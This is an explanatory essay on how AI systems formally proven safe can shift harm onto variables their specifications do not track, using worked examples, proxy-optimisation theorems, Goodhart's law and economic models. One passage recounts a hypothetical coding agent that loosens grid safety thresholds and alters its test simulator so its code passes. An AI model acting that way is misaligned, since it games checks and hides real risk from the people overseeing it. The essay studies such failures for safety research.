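# Harms that a system proven safe pushes onto quantities its specification does not track

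## What does a proof of safety cover, and what does it leave out?

A formal proof of safety shows mathematically that a system in a described environment keeps certain quantities within stated limits. Engineers already use such proofs for flight controllers, robot collision avoidance and medical device software. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to extend the method much more widely to artificial intelligence, so that developers of dangerous systems would have to show a quantitative guarantee. A proof holds for every case its premises cover, whereas testing can find failures but can't show that none remain.

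Even in those cases, a proof may cover only some of the quantities people care about. Suppose a controller must keep a building's electricity use below a cap, and it does so by cooling the building with groundwater. The proof that electricity use stays below the cap remains correct even if the neighbours' wells run dry. Electricity use is a tracked variable, a quantity that the specification limits. Groundwater is an untracked variable, one that people care about but the specification does not limit. The depletion of the groundwater is displaced harm, which is harm added to untracked variables because the system had to keep tracked ones within limits.

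### Three parts and a definition

The standard account of the architecture comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is the procedure that proves, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

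Under their Definition 3.1, a system is guaranteed safe AI if its specification, verifier and world model together produce a quantitative guarantee. The definition also sets a criterion for each part. The specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a proof certificate, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification", over-approximating conservatively where feasible.

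The world model is required to include all the effects that bear on the specification, which may be far fewer than all the effects that matter to anyone. Whoever writes the specification therefore decides what the modeller has to include. If the specification limits electricity, and groundwater has no bearing on electricity, then a model that leaves out groundwater fully meets the criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. They probably couldn't ask for more, since nobody can build a model of everything and no verifier could handle one.

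An appendix to the same paper gives a more formal version. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over next states and observations. A specification ψ assigns every pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe AI system is the tuple (π, m, ψ, V), provided that V's result falls in a permissible range. The tuple has no separate place for the task objective, which is what the system optimises while satisfying the specification, such as profit, speed or output. ψ can include the task, as it does in several of the paper's examples. If it does not, the guarantee holds whatever the system is trying to maximise.

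Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally, roughly the level of today's verified controllers. A level 7 specification encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts. Only a specification at this level would, by definition, leave no variable untracked, and researchers disagree about how close to it anyone can get.

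Most of this is still a research agenda. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59m into a version called Safeguarded AI and published the programme's first plan in February 2024 (ARIA, 2024). The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system containing a world model and specifications that would keep other AI agents within safe behaviour. In November 2025 Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that ARIA had stopped the selection for a machine-learning grant because frontier models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, moves the £18m for that work into open-source proof tools and judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely. The programme also dropped a planned funding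 call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects worth £22m in total. A later round, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, offered £2.5m to £3.5m per team and had a cut-off of 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann observes that as automated proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. That seems right, for software as much as for power grids. A firewall can be proven to let no unauthorised connection through and still refuse half of the legitimate ones, leaving the people affected to wait or call the help desk.

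### What a limit on x implies about y

Write the state of the world as a pair (x, y), where x stands for the tracked variables and y for the untracked ones. A typical specification requires x to stay inside a safe set S up to some time T, with high probability:

P(x_t ∈ S for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ, for every behaviour that the world model allows.

This requirement does not include y. If x stays inside S on some trajectory, it still does when the y values are replaced with any others, including those for an empty aquifer. So meeting the specification implies no bound on y, however small δ is.

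A limit on x can protect y if some law relates the two. For example, a cap on the coal that a power station burns also caps the carbon dioxide from that coal. But someone must include y in the model and prove a further theorem to establish that protection, and limiting x may just as easily make y worse.

Suppose a data centre gives off 20 MW of heat. Its electric chillers remove 4 MW of heat for every megawatt of electricity they use, so they would need 5 MW to remove it all. The operator can also evaporate groundwater, which takes about 1.5 cubic metres per megawatt-hour of heat and, ignoring pumps and fans, no electricity. To protect the local grid, the specification limits cooling electricity to 3 MW. The controller runs the chillers at that limit, which removes 12 MW of heat, and evaporates about 12 cubic metres of water an hour to remove the other 8 MW. Evaporation is a substitute in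 this example, meaning an action that meets a limit on a tracked variable by shifting the burden to an untracked one. The verifier passes the controller, and would pass one that used twenty times as much water, because the specification doesn't track water use.

### Why a more cautious model doesn't help

World models are never exact, which is why Definition 3.1 requires conservative over-approximation. An over-approximation is sound if it allows every behaviour the real system can produce, and it usually allows many that the system can't. If the verifier shows that x stays in S for every allowed behaviour, then x stays in S in reality too. This is why the formal world model returns a set of distributions instead of a single one. Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model specify a class of possible behaviours for each person, and that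 the verifier check the specification against every one. ARIA's *Funded projects* page gives sound over-approximation of a wide range of application domains as the ultimate goal of the theory teams in the British programme.

All of this makes the claim about x safer. To see what it does for y, go back to the data centre and suppose that nobody is sure how efficient the chillers are. A cautious modeller allows anything from 3.5 to 4.5 MW of heat per megawatt of electricity. A controller that fixes the split between chillers and water in advance must now plan for 3.5. It can count on the chillers for only 10.5 MW of heat, so it evaporates water for the remaining 9.5 MW, at 14.25 cubic metres an hour. The guarantee about electricity now survives a bad day for the chillers. Groundwater use has risen by almost a fifth, and there is still no guarantee about it. (A controller that could measure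 its own electricity use and adjust would need less of a margin, so the rise is not inevitable.)

An abstraction that keeps x and discards y can also meet the formal condition for soundness. Each real state corresponds to one or more states in a simpler model. Roughly, the model is sound if it never misses a real outcome. Any result of letting the real system take a step and then simplifying must also be reachable by simplifying first and then letting the model take the step. An abstraction that discards y can satisfy this even though it treats a full aquifer and an empty one as the same state. Soundness requires the modeller to allow for groundwater only to the extent that it feeds back on x, for example if a dry well would force the chillers back on.

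### Absent from the model, or present without a limit

The world model may leave out a quantity such as groundwater altogether. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that manages a computing centre, and they sketch a model for it that consists of tenants, resource allocation and secured hardware. The model is only a sketch, but it doesn't include water, and nothing in the specification they pair with it (efficient allocation, legal compliance, security) would obviously require anyone to add it.

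Other quantities are already in the world model, but no clause of the specification limits them. For example, a self-driving car's specification limits collisions, so its world model has to contain the other vehicles. The car can meet a very strict collision limit by waiting at every junction for an enormous gap in the traffic, while a queue forms behind it. The time those drivers lose is easy to compute from the vehicle positions in the model, but the specification doesn't limit it.

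The difference affects how the guarantee can be repaired. Adding a clause to the specification would be enough to cover the lost minutes. Before anyone could write a clause for the groundwater, they would have to think of it and then find out how the aquifer behaves.

A model can omit an ecological harm but still contain much of the information needed to estimate it. For example, a hydropower controller that must keep a reservoir below a flood mark might release water in sudden surges before storms, scouring away the gravel where fish spawn downstream. The model includes outflow, because it determines the reservoir's level, but doesn't include gravel or fish. A biologist could work out much of the damage from the modeled outflow, but proving that the reservoir stays below the flood mark doesn't require that calculation.

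A specification can cover side effects as well as a system's main goal. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a hypothetical "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes, and its specification covers the health of the ecosystem as well as the stability of the climate. If the specification left out the ecosystem, a scheme that stabilized temperatures by covering native grassland with tree plantations could satisfy it.

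A specification that limits harm as such, instead of listing variables, still misses any harm that the utilities in its model do not reflect. The same paper gives a sensible candidate definition of harm. It starts from a causal model, assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and sets a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Under this definition, emptying an aquifer lowers the utility only if somebody has made the utility depend on the aquifer. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as only a starting point, and they concede that covering the utilities and the downstream effects of an event in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

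### The test for displaced harm

A side effect is any unintended effect on an untracked variable, whatever its cause. Displaced harm is the part of it that the limit brings about. To isolate that part, compare the same system with and without the limit, holding fixed its task objective, the actions open to it and the information it has. If H is the harm to y, then

D = H(with the limit) − H(without the limit),

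and there is displaced harm when D is greater than zero.

Suppose the data centre, with the chiller efficiency known to be 4, also uses 2 cubic metres of groundwater an hour to humidify its halls, with or without the cap. We can measure harm in cubic metres of groundwater if the aquifer refills slowly. Under the cap, the centre draws 14 cubic metres an hour. Without the cap, it would use only the chillers for cooling, assuming electricity is cheaper, and would draw 2. If it were switched off, it would draw none. The displaced harm is therefore 12 cubic metres an hour. The 2 used for humidifying are an ordinary side effect, because the centre would still draw them if the cap were lifted.

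A different comparison, common in this field, is with a system that is switched off. Ammann, for instance, mentions specifications that bound the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a do-nothing counterfactual. Measured that way, the data centre's effect on the aquifer is 14, whereas the 12 measures the effect of the *cap*.

D can also be negative, as with the coal cap, which reduces carbon dioxide as well. A positive D means only that keeping x safe caused harm that the guarantee does not cover. It does not show that the limit was a mistake. A blackout may well be worse than the loss of 12 cubic metres an hour, and most people would accept some waiting at junctions in exchange for fewer crashes.

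The test has some awkward corners:

- Two limits can each be enough to force the same substitute. If a night-time noise rule restricts the chillers to 3 MW just as the electricity cap does, then lifting either rule alone changes nothing at night, and D comes out as zero both times. One has to lift both together to see the 12.
- Sometimes the limit is the condition on which the system exists at all. If the authorities would never have licensed the data centre without the cap, "the same system without the limit" describes something that could not have happened. The comparison still isolates what the cap does to the system's behaviour, but it is no longer a forecast of what repealing the cap would do.
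- Nobody can observe both sides of the comparison at once. Where y is missing from the world model, rerunning the model without the limit won't reveal D either, so the evidence has to come from measurements outside it or from a richer model.

Displaced harm differs from two more familiar ways for a verified system to go wrong. One is an inaccurate model of x. Suppose the chillers perform worse than even the cautious modeller allowed for, and electricity use, the tracked variable, rises above its 3 MW limit. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to discount a guarantee for this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With hourly steps for a year and an ε of one in ten thousand, the assured probability falls to about 42%. They also propose monitoring the system as it runs,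 so that a trustworthy backup can take over if observations stop fitting the model. Such a monitor would detect the failing chillers, but it would miss the harm in the original case, because electricity use stays at 3 MW as the model predicts while the water table keeps falling.

The other is a software bug, where the program that runs differs from the policy the verifier examined, or does not do what its designers intended. Designers can fix a bug by correcting the code. The data centre's controller already does what its designers asked and what the verifier checked, so to change the result they would have to change the specification, the task objective or the means of cooling.

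## Why would a system that obeys its limits push harm elsewhere?

A system can usually keep a tracked variable within its limit in more than one way, and it chooses among them by its task objective. If the way that best meets the objective damages something that neither the objective nor the specification counts, nothing in either one steers the system away from it. That is why the data centre's controller turned to evaporation.

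### A river and an aquifer

A hypothetical plant produces 10 units of waste heat. Unless the plant acts, the heat enters a river and does £8 of damage per unit, which the plant does not pay for. The plant can avoid a unit of heat by cutting output, which loses it £5 in profit, or it can carry the heat away with groundwater. Pumping costs the plant £1 per unit of heat but does £9 of damage to other people who rely on the aquifer. The controller minimises the plant's own costs within the limits in its specification, and a verifier has proved that it will respect those limits.

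| What the specification bans | What the controller does | Cost to the plant | Damage to the river | Damage to groundwater users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Releases the heat | £0 | £80 | £0 | £80 |
| Heat in the river | Pumps groundwater | £10 | £0 | £90 | £100 |
| Heat in the river and pumping | Cuts output | £50 | £0 | £0 | £50 |

With no limit, the controller releases the heat into the river because anything else would cost the plant money. A limit on the river alone makes the controller switch to groundwater, and the total rises to £100. If the specification tracks both variables, the controller has to cut output, and the total falls to £50.

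The displaced harm in the middle row is £90, because the plant would pump no groundwater without the limit. The limit also prevents £80 of damage to the river, and the pumping costs the plant £10, so the net loss is £20.

To see what these results depend on, write *a* for the cost to the system of really abating a unit of harm, *g* for the cost to the system of the substitute, *h* for the damage the substitute does to others, and *r* for the damage that the limit removes. If the controller pumps for *n* of the 10 units and cuts output for the rest, the plant pays

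gn + a(10 − n) = 10a − (a − g)n.

Whenever *g* is smaller than *a*, each further unit of pumping saves the plant money (£4 here), so the controller pumps for all ten. Harm therefore moves when the substitute is cheaper to the system than real abatement:

g < a.

Each unit that the plant cools with groundwater costs everyone together *g* + *h*, compared with *r* if the heat had gone into the river. The limit therefore makes matters worse overall when the substitute's cost plus its damage exceeds the damage removed:

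g + h > r.

In the example, £1 is less than £5, and £10 is more than £8.

The damage *h* doesn't affect whether the controller shifts harm to groundwater. It would pump just as readily if *h* were £900 a unit. But *h* matters a great deal in judging whether the shift is a problem. If *h* were £6, the limit on the river would bring the total to £70, which is better than no limit but worse than the £50 from cutting output. If *h* were £3, the total would be £40, and groundwater would be the best way to protect the river. A ban on pumping would then raise the total by £10. So displaced harm doesn't by itself show that the system should stop using the substitute, which depends on whether *g* + *h* exceeds *a*.

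Tracking both variables is worthwhile here because cutting output costs less than the damage to the river. If cutting output cost £12 a unit, the total cost with both limits would be £120, and the group as a whole would be better off with no limits.

Substitutes often get more expensive with use. Suppose the first unit of pumping costs £1, the second £4 and the third £7, because the wells have to go deeper. The controller then pumps for two units and cuts output for the other eight. The plant pays £45 and groundwater users suffer £18 of damage. The total is £63, compared with £80 if there were no limit. The comparison of *g* with *a* applies to each unit separately, so the controller stops shifting harm once the next unit of the substitute costs more than real abatement.

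All of this assumes that the controller knows about the well. A controller that could only adjust output would have produced the £50 result under the river limit alone, so the more capable controller does more damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result about agents that maximise a fixed, imperfect objective defined over outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe requires an agent competent enough to find extreme strategies.

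Their example is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep the code passing. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The theorem depends on strong conditions. In its basic form, for example, learning how good one outcome is must reveal nothing about any other. But the point about competence also applies to the plant, because a system can only use a substitute it can find.

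### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

The plant has one substitute with a known price. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case of a system whose objective omits some of what people value.

In one model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people want more of each. Utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. No attribute can fall below its floor bᵢ. The designer can mention only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and gives the system a proxy utility, a measurable stand-in for what people want, that depends on those J alone. The system then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy utility approaches its highest feasible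 value. The model assumes nothing else about the route.

Their example is a content recommender. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The model requires this sum of squares to rise with each attribute, which it does only when the attributes are not negative, so we set a minimum of zero for each.

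Suppose all four attributes start at 5. Their squares add up to exactly 100, and the utility of 20 is the highest possible. A system rewarded only for ad revenue and engagement quality puts half of the budget into each, raising both to √50, or about 7.1, and cutting diversity and well-being to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to the same 14.1. In general, rewarding J of the four attributes equally gives a utility of 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute and about 17.3 for three.

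Utility can rise before it falls. Suppose ad revenue and engagement quality start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 5, and some of the budget is unused. The system can raise the two rewarded attributes to 5 without reducing the others, which increases utility from 14 to 20. After that, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being to raise them further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar pattern for their recommender, with an early gain, a plateau and a rapid decline.

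The zeros follow from their Theorem 1, which covers any continuous proxy utility that rises with each attribute it mentions. If the system settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there.

The recommender can illustrate the proof. Suppose the rewarded attributes stand at 7 and the other two at 1. The system can cut well-being to 0 and use the freed unit of budget to raise ad revenue from 7 to about 7.07. This raises the proxy by 0.07, so the earlier state did not maximize it. Utility falls by 0.93, but the system's objective does not include well-being. The same step is possible wherever an unmentioned attribute is above its floor.

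Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how bad such a trade is with what they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

or roughly the utility that a little more of the budget would buy if the system spent it on that attribute. In the recommender, this equals 1/(2sᵢ). When every attribute is at 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no reallocation can help. When the rewarded attributes are at 7 and the others at 1, the sensitivities are about 0.07 and 0.5. Resources are then worth seven times as much in the places the system is taking them from.

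Theorem 1 does not show that the floor is a bad outcome. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines one case in which the rewarded attribute counts for twice as much as the neglected one and uses resources at the same rate. Trading the neglected attribute for the rewarded one then always gains more than it loses, so maximising the proxy leads to the best possible state.

Theorem 2 shows that the result can be arbitrarily bad if, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimisation eventually brings utility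 down to u or lower whenever the floor of k lies below B. The condition holds, for instance, when each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, given two technical restrictions on U and C.

In another example from Neth, utility is x + y, a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the system's reward depends only on x. The system lowers y to its floor because this lets x rise, but x stays below about 4.33 however low y goes. With a floor of 0 under y, x ends at about 4.25, and so does utility. With a floor of −10, x would reach only about 4.32 and utility would be about −5.7. With a floor of −100, utility would be about −95.7.

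Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail:

- It is too weak, because the floors may be high enough to prevent any loss. If x and y both start at 2, utility is 4, and maximising x raises it to 4.25. The recommender that started with a utility of 14 also ends slightly better off, at 14.1.
- It is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. Maximising a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

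Neth proposes an alternative condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The recommender meets this condition when all four attributes start at 5, because no state with well-being at zero has utility above 17.3.

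Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for something like an aquifer, which has a definite floor and a level that people can measure today. Applying it still requires judging that no gain elsewhere could make up for an empty aquifer, a judgement that can't be derived from mathematics. Neth also points out that these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon it gets there.

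Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, gains in the proxy become real gains if the system holds every unmentioned attribute fixed or, under further assumptions, if people revise the proxy often enough. Their theorems are closely related to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The task objective supplies the pressure

A system can satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike the proxy in these theorems. The recommender's proxy always rewards more ad revenue, whereas a ban on heat in the river does not reward cooling the river further. Dalrymple and colleagues require that complete satisfaction be possible "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so they exclude specifications that contain unbounded evaluations of the state of the world.

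This removes some of the pressure to push harm elsewhere. The plant stops pumping after 10 units because the river then receives no heat. A controller rewarded for every further degree of cooling, with no costs to consider, would keep pumping until the aquifer was empty. For a given output, the displaced harm therefore can't exceed £90, the harm from meeting the whole limit with groundwater.

No amount of profit fully satisfies the plant's objective. Guaranteed safe AI also does not restrict how developers produce the system inside it, so that system may be a very powerful optimiser. Each unit of heat brings £5 of profit and costs £1 to cool with groundwater, so the plant gains £4 from every extra unit. If it doubles its output, the river still receives no heat, but the damage to groundwater users doubles to £180.

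The proof of Theorem 1 can be extended to a system that maximises its task objective within a specification, with the task objective replacing the proxy and the specification added as a constraint on what is feasible. If a state meets the limits but has an attribute above its floor that neither the specification nor the task objective includes, the system can lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources for the task without changing the tracked variables. The limits still hold and the task objective is higher, so the original state was not optimal.

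However, this argument doesn't show that the limit *causes* the harm. Suppose the recommender's task is to maximise ad revenue alone. Without a limit, ad revenue ends at 10 and everything else at zero, for a utility of 10. With a limit that keeps engagement quality at 6 or more, ad revenue ends at 8 and engagement quality at 6, for a utility of 14. Diversity and well-being end at zero either way, so the limit has made people better off without displacing any harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every sacrifice frees resources for every other purpose, so a maximiser drains the unmentioned attributes with or without a limit. Their theorems therefore explain ordinary side effects better than displaced harm.

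Displacement requires an untracked variable that the system would otherwise have left at least partly alone. Without the limit on the river, the plant gains nothing from pumping groundwater, which costs it £1 a unit. Once the limit applies, each unit pumped saves £5 of output. The limit therefore creates a trade-off between profit and groundwater, and the logic of Theorem 1 then applies until the river is free of heat.

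If the controller had no task objective, pumping and cutting output would be equally good ways to meet the limit, so nothing would steer the controller toward or away from groundwater.

An objective that mentions every variable can still cause harm if it gets the trade-offs between them wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but weigh the attributes differently than people do. They consider the states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the attributes are bounded, some such proxy will drive the world to a utility of η or less if one of these states has a utility that low, and otherwise none will. In the recommender, giving ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the other three attributes lowers utility to about 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 from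 leaving two attributes out. Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

A loose limit in a specification can be a similar mistake. Suppose the plant's specification bans heat in the river but allows 6 units of pumping. The controller pumps for 6 units and cuts output for the other 4, and the total comes to £80, the same as with no specification.

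### When a limit displaces nothing

In several ordinary situations the displaced harm is zero:

- The system would have stayed within the limit anyway, so the limit does not change its behaviour.
- Real abatement is the cheaper option. If pumping cost £6 a unit, the plant would cut output without any rule about groundwater.
- The system cannot use the substitute, for example because the plant has no well.
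- The system would have done the same damage without the limit, as with the water that humidifies the data centre's halls.

A limit can also reduce harm to untracked variables, as the coal cap does. Economists have studied this question for factories and power stations that emit two pollutants. Ambec and Coria (2015), in *Policy spillovers in the regulation of multiple pollutants*, write the cost of cutting one pollutant by q₁ and another by q₂ as

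mq₁²/2 + mq₂²/2 + ωq₁q₂.

Cutting one pollutant makes it cheaper to cut the other if ω is negative (the cuts are complements) and more expensive if ω is positive (the cuts are substitutes).

Suppose a regulator requires a cut of q₁ in the first pollutant and ignores the second. The polluter's cheapest cut in the second is then q₂ = −ωq₁/m. With m = 4, ω = −1 and a required cut of 8, the polluter also cuts the second pollutant by 2. Ambec and Coria do not allow negative cuts, so in their model a positive ω leaves emissions of the second pollutant unchanged. Without that restriction, setting ω to +1 would raise those emissions by 2.

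Whether reducing one harm increases or reduces another may depend on the method a polluter chooses. Ambec and Coria give the example of coal power stations that must reduce local air pollution. Scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, use energy and so increase carbon dioxide emissions, whereas replacing the coal with renewable sources reduces both. They also cite an estimate that the twenty largest emitters would cut their greenhouse gases by 13.5% purely for side benefits such as cleaner local air. Scrubbers and renewables could both satisfy a specification that tracks only local pollution, so the choice between them would depend on the task objective.

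The effect of taxing one pollutant also depends on the rules for a second. *Multiple Pollutants, Co-Benefits, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies* (Fullerton and Karney, 2018) analyses a tax increase on one pollutant when another already faces a tax or a system of permits. The effect on the other pollutant can be good or bad, depending on whether a higher price for one raises or lowers the use of the other, and whether the other's price is above or below the damage it does. These conditions correspond closely to those for the plant, where groundwater is a substitute for cutting output and its users bear £9 of damage that the plant does not pay for. When the paper models a carbon tax on American electricity, the benefits from changes in sulphur dioxide are larger than the direct benefits for plausible parameters.

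A groundwater charge above £4 a unit would make pumping more expensive than cutting output, so it would change the plant's behaviour even if it were less than the full damage. The charge makes the damage part of the task objective, so the specification can stay as it is.

Even cutting output reduces pollution only if nobody else makes up the shortfall. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of economic research, describes how rules that cover only some polluters can shift supply to the others and may even increase total pollution. If the plant's customers turned to an unregulated rival on another river, the harm would move there, although the plant itself had used no substitute.

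## Is this the same as Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Suppose a central bank notices that inflation follows the money supply and sets a target for the money supply. Banks and their customers may then change how they hold money, and the central bank may hit its target without controlling inflation.

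Displaced harm resembles Goodhart's law because in both cases someone controls one quantity and the overall outcome is disappointing. Under Goodhart's law, this happens because the controlled quantity stops reflecting the goal, whereas with displaced harm that quantity stays safe and the loss falls on another one.

### How a measure stops working

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

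- **Regressional:** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. A company that hires the applicants with the best interview scores gets some who merely had a good day.
- **Extremal:** The relationship breaks down at extreme values of the proxy. If wind gauges read too low in storms, measured wind speed becomes a poor guide to storm damage.
- **Causal:** Intervening on the proxy changes or bypasses its link to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anyone anything.
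- **Adversarial:** Other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The regressional variant is unavoidable but often mild. If skill and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an applicant who scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points more skilled, so the company should still hire the top scorers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the severity depends heavily on rare, large errors. If the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among those scores a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal.

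### A cool river and a misleading thermometer

When the plant pumps groundwater to keep its heat out of the river, a thermometer in the river correctly shows no added heat.

Suppose the plant pumps no groundwater and instead moves its outlet to just downstream of the thermometer. This is a Goodhart effect, because the thermometer gives the same reading while the river still suffers £80 of damage. More thermometers in the river would detect the moved outlet, but none, however accurate, would detect the damage to groundwater users.

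The two problems overlap when the tracked variable is a proxy for overall safety. Suppose the regulator limited river heat to protect all of the valley's water. Plants used to reduce heat by cutting output, so river heat was a good guide to total water damage. Once the limit makes pumping worthwhile, river heat falls to zero while total water damage rises from £80 to £90, all of it now borne by groundwater users. This fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, in which an incentive leads an agent to change something that had stayed constant when the regulator chose the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender is another example of the overlap, since its designer used two attributes as a proxy for four.

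One could object that displaced harm is always a Goodhart effect, because every safety specification is a proxy for safety as a whole. This is partly right, since people will naturally read "guaranteed safe" as a claim about everything that matters. But the moved outlet and the pumping need different repairs. The regulator would have to fix the thermometers to deal with the moved outlet. The limit that leads to pumping already protects the river, so the regulator would do better to keep it and add a limit or charge for groundwater.

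### One measured task and one unmeasured task

In a standard economic model, workers shift their effort towards whatever their employer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills that the tests cover.

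In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school values the results at B(t₁, t₂) but observes only a test score, which equals t₁ plus random noise. It pays the teacher a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point. The teacher gets some satisfaction from teaching, and so puts effort into both tasks even without a bonus.

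Write B₁ and B₂ for the value of a little more effort on each task, and C₁ and C₂ for its cost to the teacher. C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of t₁ raises C₂, and it is positive when the tasks compete for effort. C₂₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of t₂ raises C₂. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus follows in a few steps:

1. The teacher increases t₁ until another unit costs as much as it pays, so C₁ = α. Nothing rewards t₂, so the teacher stops where C₂ = 0.
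2. Suppose a higher bonus brings forth one more small unit of t₁. This raises C₂ by C₁₂, and the teacher cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring C₂ back to zero.
3. The school therefore gains B₁ on basic skills and loses B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂ on higher-order thinking. The extra unit of t₁ costs the teacher α, and the small cut in t₂ neither costs nor saves anything, because C₂ is zero.
4. Raising the bonus is worthwhile until the net gain equals the cost:

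α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

If both tasks are worth 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 1 if the tasks did not compete.

To see what a bonus of 1 would do, let the cost function be C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂, which has the required ratio of 0.5, and let B = t₁ + t₂.

| Bonus | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Change in B − C compared with no bonus |
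|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | +0.17 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |

Paying the teacher a bonus equal to the full value of basic skills raises test scores by two thirds, but leaves the school and the teacher together no better off than paying no bonus.

Risk lowers the best bonus further. If r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise, the formula's right-hand side is divided by 1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂), where C₁₁ is how much an extra unit of t₁ raises C₁. With rσ² = 1, the best bonus in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.29.

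The best bonus can also be zero. In an example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without care, and the contractor can shift attention freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality draws all the attention away from care. The best contract then pays a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Conversely, if work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should exceed the measured task's own value. The coal cap that also reduces carbon dioxide is similar.

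A safety specification sets a limit instead of paying a bonus, but the same reasoning applies to how strict the limit should be. If the school could observe t₁ and required a minimum of 2.67, the teacher's efforts would be the same as with a bonus of 0.5. A school that considered only basic skills and the teacher's costs would choose a minimum of 3.33, which would be no better than having no rule. Anything stricter would be worse.

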